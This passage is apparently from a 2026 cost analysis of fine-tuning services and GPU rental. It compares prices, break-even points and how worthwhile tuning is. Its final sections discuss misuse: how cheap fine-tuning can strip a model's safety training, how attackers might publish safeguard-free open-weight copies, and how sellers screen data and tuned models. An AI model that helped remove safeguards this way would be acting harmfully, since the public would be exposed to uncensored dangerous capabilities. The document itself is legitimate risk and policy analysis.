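| Total | $14.92 | $19.18 | $1,064 |

The total for Qwen3-8B rose by 29%, and sampling now accounts for half of it. A supervised job of the same length would have risen in price by only 10%. On Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest model on Tinker, the job costs 55 times as much as on Qwen3-8B.

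At OpenAI's rate of $100 an hour for o4-mini, $19.18 would buy eleven and a half minutes of reinforcement fine-tuning, and $1,064 would buy more than ten hours. This doesn't show which service is cheaper, because the number of tokens OpenAI's machines process in an hour varies from job to job. A slow grader, for instance, raises the bill when a service charges by the hour, but not when it charges by the token. The models also differ, so training on the same number of tokens might not improve them equally.

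Fireworks' comparison with Tinker shows how much such conversions depend on their assumptions. It covers only the generation of answers in a job where a model acts as an agent over several turns. The default case has 1,000 attempts of eight turns each on Kimi K2.6. The prompt starts at 8,000 tokens and grows by 12,000 every turn, so the model processes 400 million prompt tokens, of which only 92 million are new. In May, Fireworks assumed that Tinker charged the full price for every repeated token, and calculated a cost of $2,265 on Tinker and $284 on eight dedicated GPUs at Fireworks.

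With November's prices and Tinker's discount for repeated text, the same job costs $427 on Tinker and $356 on Fireworks. Fireworks' price advantage has shrunk from a factor of eight to 1.2, and it depends on the GPUs always being busy. At half the assumed speed, the Fireworks bill doubles to $711.

Fireworks has removed its managed service for reinforcement fine-tuning and now directs customers to its Training API, where they write the training loop themselves, as on Tinker.

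### New models at higher prices

On 12 June 2026, Thinking Machines retired 20 models, which mattered more to many Tinker customers than the July price rise. Its *Model Deprecations* names a replacement for each model. Most of the replacements cost more to train, as in these examples (in dollars per million tokens).

| Retired model | Training, Jan 2026 | Replacement | Training, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
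| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.09 | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 1.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 1.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.36 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.18 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2.04 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 6.60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.16 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 1.18 |

Switching from Qwen3-30B-A3B to its replacement nearly tripled a customer's training price, from $0.36 to $1.07, and the July increase then raised it about 10%, to $1.18. Customers who stayed with Qwen3-8B, which Tinker still offers, faced only the 10% increase.

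The replacements are newer and generally better models, so customers who pay more are partly paying for higher quality. But a customer whose task needed only a model with 1 billion parameters now has to pay 16 times as much per token for the recommended replacement. By contrast, training costs 63% less on the replacement for Llama-3.1-70B, which uses 3 billion parameters per token instead of 70 billion. The highest training price rose from $3.38 in January to $32 in November because Tinker added much larger models.

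### Renting the hardware instead

Customers with working training code can rent a GPU instead of using a fine-tuning service. Huynh estimates that training an 8-billion-parameter model on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, costs about $0.09 per million tokens. This is based on a speed of 14 million tokens an hour and Beam's rental price of $1.30 an hour. The costs of the standard job of 3 million trained tokens on Qwen3-8B compare as follows.

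| Where | Per million tokens | Standard job |
|---|---|---|
| Google, August 2026 | $4.18 | $12.54 |
| Together, June 2026, LoRA | $0.48 | $1.44 |
| Tinker, November 2026 | $0.44 | $1.32 |
| Rented A100, July 2026 | $0.09 | $0.28 |

Google's price is hard to explain by the size of the model, since Google Cloud charges only $0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The estimate for the A100 comes from a company that rents them out, and it assumes the GPU is never idle. A customer also pays for the time it takes to load the model, fix bugs and repeat failed runs. At Tinker's current price, the figures in the example imply that renting is cheaper once the GPU is busy about 21% of the time. Huynh more cautiously puts the break-even point at 40 to 50% utilization.

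Renting a machine saves about a dollar on the standard job, which wouldn't pay for the time needed to set it up. For someone who trains on 10 billion tokens a year, renting would save about $3,500.

Renting GPUs makes less sense for very large models. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill ten B300s. Ten B300s cost $150 an hour at Fireworks' rate, so the $1,064 that Tinker charges for the reinforcement learning job would pay for about seven hours, including any time spent getting the GPUs to work together. Huynh, too, recommends Tinker for mixtures of experts with hundreds of billions of parameters.

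## What the prices mean for customization and misuse

A customer who tunes a model in order to shorten prompts pays for training once and then saves a little on every call. The job has paid for itself after

break-even calls = training cost / saving per call

The standard job on GPT-4.1 mini costs $15. Suppose it lets the customer cut a prompt from 3,000 tokens to 500, with answers of 200 tokens either way. At $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens, a call to the base model costs $0.00152. The tuned model costs twice as much per token, but the shorter prompt lowers the cost of a call to $0.00104. At a saving of $0.00048 per call, the customer recovers the $15 after 31,250 calls, or about a month for a shop with 1,000 inquiries a day.

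Prompt caching reverses this result. If 2,500 of the prompt's tokens are the same every time, the base model's cached price of $0.10 per million applies to them, and a call costs $0.00077. The tuned model then costs 35% more per call, so tuning never saves money. This assumes that requests arrive often enough to keep the prompt in the cache. If fewer than 64% of requests use the cached prompt, the tuned model is cheaper per call again.

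The markup matters too. The table keeps the $15 job and the base prices of GPT-4.1 mini and changes only the markup.

| Markup | Tuned call | Break-even without caching | Break-even with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.00052 | 15,000 calls | 60,000 calls |
| 1.5 | $0.00078 | 20,270 calls | never |
| 2 | $0.00104 | 31,250 calls | never |
| 3 | $0.00156 | never | never |

With caching, fine-tuning at a markup of 1.5, as on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, loses a thousandth of a cent per call.

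In 2023, OpenAI said that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo could cut costs by shortening prompts, but it charged eight times as much per token for the fine-tuned model as for the base model. A customer who used fine-tuning to cut a prompt from 3,000 tokens to 300 saved money only if the answers were shorter than about 64 tokens. Such savings are still hard to get, now because caching makes it cheaper to reuse a long prompt.

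### Replacing a large model with a small one

The savings are much bigger when a small tuned model replaces a large one. OpenAI suggests collecting good answers from GPT-4.1 and tuning GPT-4.1 mini on them. With the same prompts as before, a call to GPT-4.1 costs $0.0076, or $0.00385 with caching. Switching to the tuned mini model recovers the $15 tuning cost after about 2,300 calls, or 5,300 with caching. Generating the training examples with GPT-4.1 would add about $11 to that cost.

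Both models are about to retire, but the same calculation works with current ones. The standard job on Gemini 3.5 Flash costs $30, and a call to the tuned model costs $0.0038. OpenAI charges $8 for input and $40 for output on GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable public model. If the tuned Gemini could do the same job, it would pay for itself after about 1,100 calls, or 3,300 with caching. Against the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 and $10, it would take about 7,200 calls without caching, and with caching tuning would never pay. (This ignores the difference between the two companies' tokenizers.)

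### Costs outside the price list

In the GPT-4.1 mini example without caching, a million calls save $480, which pays for little staff time. If an employee spends 20 hours preparing examples and testing the result, at $75 an hour, the total investment rises from $15 to $1,515, and the break-even point rises from 31,250 calls to almost 3.2 million.

Some of this work has to happen before training. OpenAI tells customers to build a reliable test first, so they can tell whether the tuned model is better than the base model. It also advises rethinking the task or the prompt if the first 50 examples make no difference. Microsoft acknowledges that tuning can get expensive when finding a good model takes several experiments. Ten attempts at the standard job on GPT-4.1 mini cost $150, which is still small compared with the wages.

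Hosting fees also raise the threshold, but their effect depends on the number of calls per hour. In 2024, Microsoft charged $1.70 an hour, with no markup, for some models. On those terms, covering the hosting fee in the example takes 1,700 calls an hour, or 6,800 with caching.

When the base model retires, the customer has to train and test again. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the shutdown of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini only three months ahead. A customer who tuned GPT-4.1 mini at its release in April 2025 needed about 50 calls a day to recover the $15 before the shutdown, while one who trains on the last permitted day will need about 3,900. Microsoft extended support for tuned GPT-4o models partly because some customers lacked the time to retrain and evaluate replacements.

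### Whether tuning is still worthwhile

Companies tune models for quality as well as cost. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) argues that a company that needs consistent output at scale has to change the model's behavior, which prompts and retrieved documents don't do. Lin Qiao, chief executive of Fireworks, made a similar case in a talk that Sequoia Capital published as *When (and How) to Post-Train Your Own AI Models*. Qiao's examples include Genspark, whose tuned model for office work slightly outperformed a frontier model at a fifth to a tenth of the cost. Fireworks sells tuning and chose the examples, so they show what is possible rather than what a typical customer gets.

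Tuning can also make a product faster, because a smaller model with a shorter prompt requires less computation. A customer who tunes an open-weight model and keeps a copy can continue using it after the seller retires it, but not every seller allows downloads. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* let customers download what they train, while Microsoft doesn't allow downloads of models tuned for its serverless service.

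The case against tuning is that untuned models have become good and cheap. From 30 July 2026, OpenAI charged $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output on GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest model at the time. By September, GPT-6 Luna cost half as much for input and less than half as much for output. With the full 3,000-token prompt and no caching, a call to GPT-6 Luna costs $0.0004, under 40% of the price of the tuned GPT-4.1 mini call. GPT-6 Luna could generate almost 1,500 tokens per answer, including any reasoning, before its call cost as much as the tuned model's.

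The consultant Rinat Abdullin, whom Sawers quotes, accepts that fine-tuning works but considers it too expensive, risky and slow compared with improving prompts and tools. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring software, says a few companies with their own machine learning teams train more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model without fine-tuning the model itself.

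Voss's description fits the arithmetic. Preparation costs about the same for ten thousand calls as for ten million, so only heavy users make enough calls to justify it. Qiao similarly advises starting with prompts and tuning once the product has found its market, because only then does it produce useful data. For a small customer who mainly wants a lower bill, a cheap new model with a cached prompt is now usually the better choice. Tuning remains attractive for a company with heavy traffic, a specialized task and a large model it would like to replace.

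### What misuse costs

Research since 2023 has found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training for little money, as Stanford HAI (2024) told policymakers. The standard job costs $75 on GPT-4.1 and $1.32 on Qwen3-8B at Tinker, and it cost only $90 on Davinci in December 2021. Few people with a serious plan to do harm would give up over a bill of that size. For small jobs, then, training prices can't be preventing much misuse, and falling prices remove little protection.

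The training bill is also just part of the cost. A malicious user needs suitable data, the skill to train and test a model, several attempts, and access to a model that can be tuned. Suppose the data and the work are worth $5,000 and ten attempts at the standard job cost $750 in total. Halving the price of training would then lower the overall cost by 6.5%. Easier tools may matter more. For example, Tinker customers can write a training program as if for a single processor, and the service spreads the work over many GPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

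This argument is weaker for reinforcement fine-tuning of the largest open-weight models. It takes more computation, and also more skill because the customer has to define a grader for the task (OpenAI, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*). The modest reinforcement job on Kimi K3.1 Pro in the previous section cost $1,064. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, considers a far larger effort by a hypothetical attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget that could run to seven figures.

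A million dollars would pay for about 940 of those Kimi jobs. Price excludes people at that scale, but a tenfold fall would bring the project within reach of groups with $100,000. They would still need everything else on the list, and Wallace and colleagues thought that assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice has. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly expect well-resourced actors to account for most of this risk, because the largest models take so much computing power and skill to tune and run. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is a joint document from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

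However, Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team could remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified copy for ordinary users to download and run. Those users would pay nothing for training. They would need hardware, which is a real obstacle for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro but a minor one for a small model.

### Screening and access checks

Sellers limit misuse mainly by refusing to train or deploy some models. In 2023, OpenAI said it screened training data with its moderation system and a GPT-4-based filter. It now also tests the finished model in 13 safety categories, including illicit advice and instructions for self-harm, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail.

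Microsoft also checks before and after training. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a training job fails if the data contains too much violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content. After training, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the tuned model to see how often it produces harmful answers. Customers can't adjust the thresholds for either check. Microsoft doesn't charge for blocked jobs, so any deterrent comes from the refusal rather than the price.

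A host can also monitor how customers use a tuned model and close their accounts. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* places hosted tuning between ordinary access and the release of weights because it allows more misuse than ordinary access but lets the host keep these controls. However, the company can't monitor a model tuned on Tinker after a customer downloads it.

Safety screening can add expenses for honest customers that don't appear in sellers' listed prices. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer reports that OpenAI rejected a harmless file as unsafe, and another complains of spending time and money on a dataset before it was blocked a month later. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated a job with the same data and settings and got a model that failed checks the first one had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had since rolled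 out an update to fix the problem. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that stricter checks would add to preparation costs, which already exceed most training bills.

Restricting who may buy is a less precise control. OpenAI restricted fine-tuning this way in May 2026, when it turned away new organizations, though the reasons it gave were about demand. It also restricts who may buy some models that customers can't tune. It charges the same for GPT-6 Rosalind, its life sciences model, as for GPT-6 Astra, but sells Rosalind only to customers vetted through a trusted-access program.

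### OpenAI's closure and open-weight models

None of these checks apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model and tunes it on their own hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put the lag at several months. The models OpenAI still offered for tuning in May 2026 were a year old, so the best open-weight models had probably caught up with them.

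The closure therefore does little to hinder a capable attacker. It may stop some casual ones, since many people lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. But casual users can also switch to another hosted service, and those who move to their own machines no longer have their data screened, so the net effect on misuse is probably close to zero.

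Developers of open-weight models have to decide how to limit misuse before release, because they can't recall the weights afterwards. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids users to remove safeguards from its Inkling models, but the company assumed in its risk assessment that some would. It tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and found that they offered no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models did. OpenAI had earlier run a similar test on its open-weight model gpt-oss. Even after tuning with OpenAI's own training tools, gpt-oss stayed below the company's "High" risk level for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

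Both companies were judging their own products. Thinking Machines also used a relative standard, asking whether Inkling would add to the risk from models already available. Each release raises the baseline for the next, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 more slowly, first to vetted security partners for testing and then more broadly, and published the weights last.

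Removing dangerous material before training a model could make the price of fine-tuning matter more, because anyone who wants the missing knowledge has to teach it to the model, which takes data, skill and many more trained tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this approach with resisting harmful tuning ten times as well as defenses added after training. OpenAI used a milder version for gpt-oss, cutting several biology-related datasets by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such cut.
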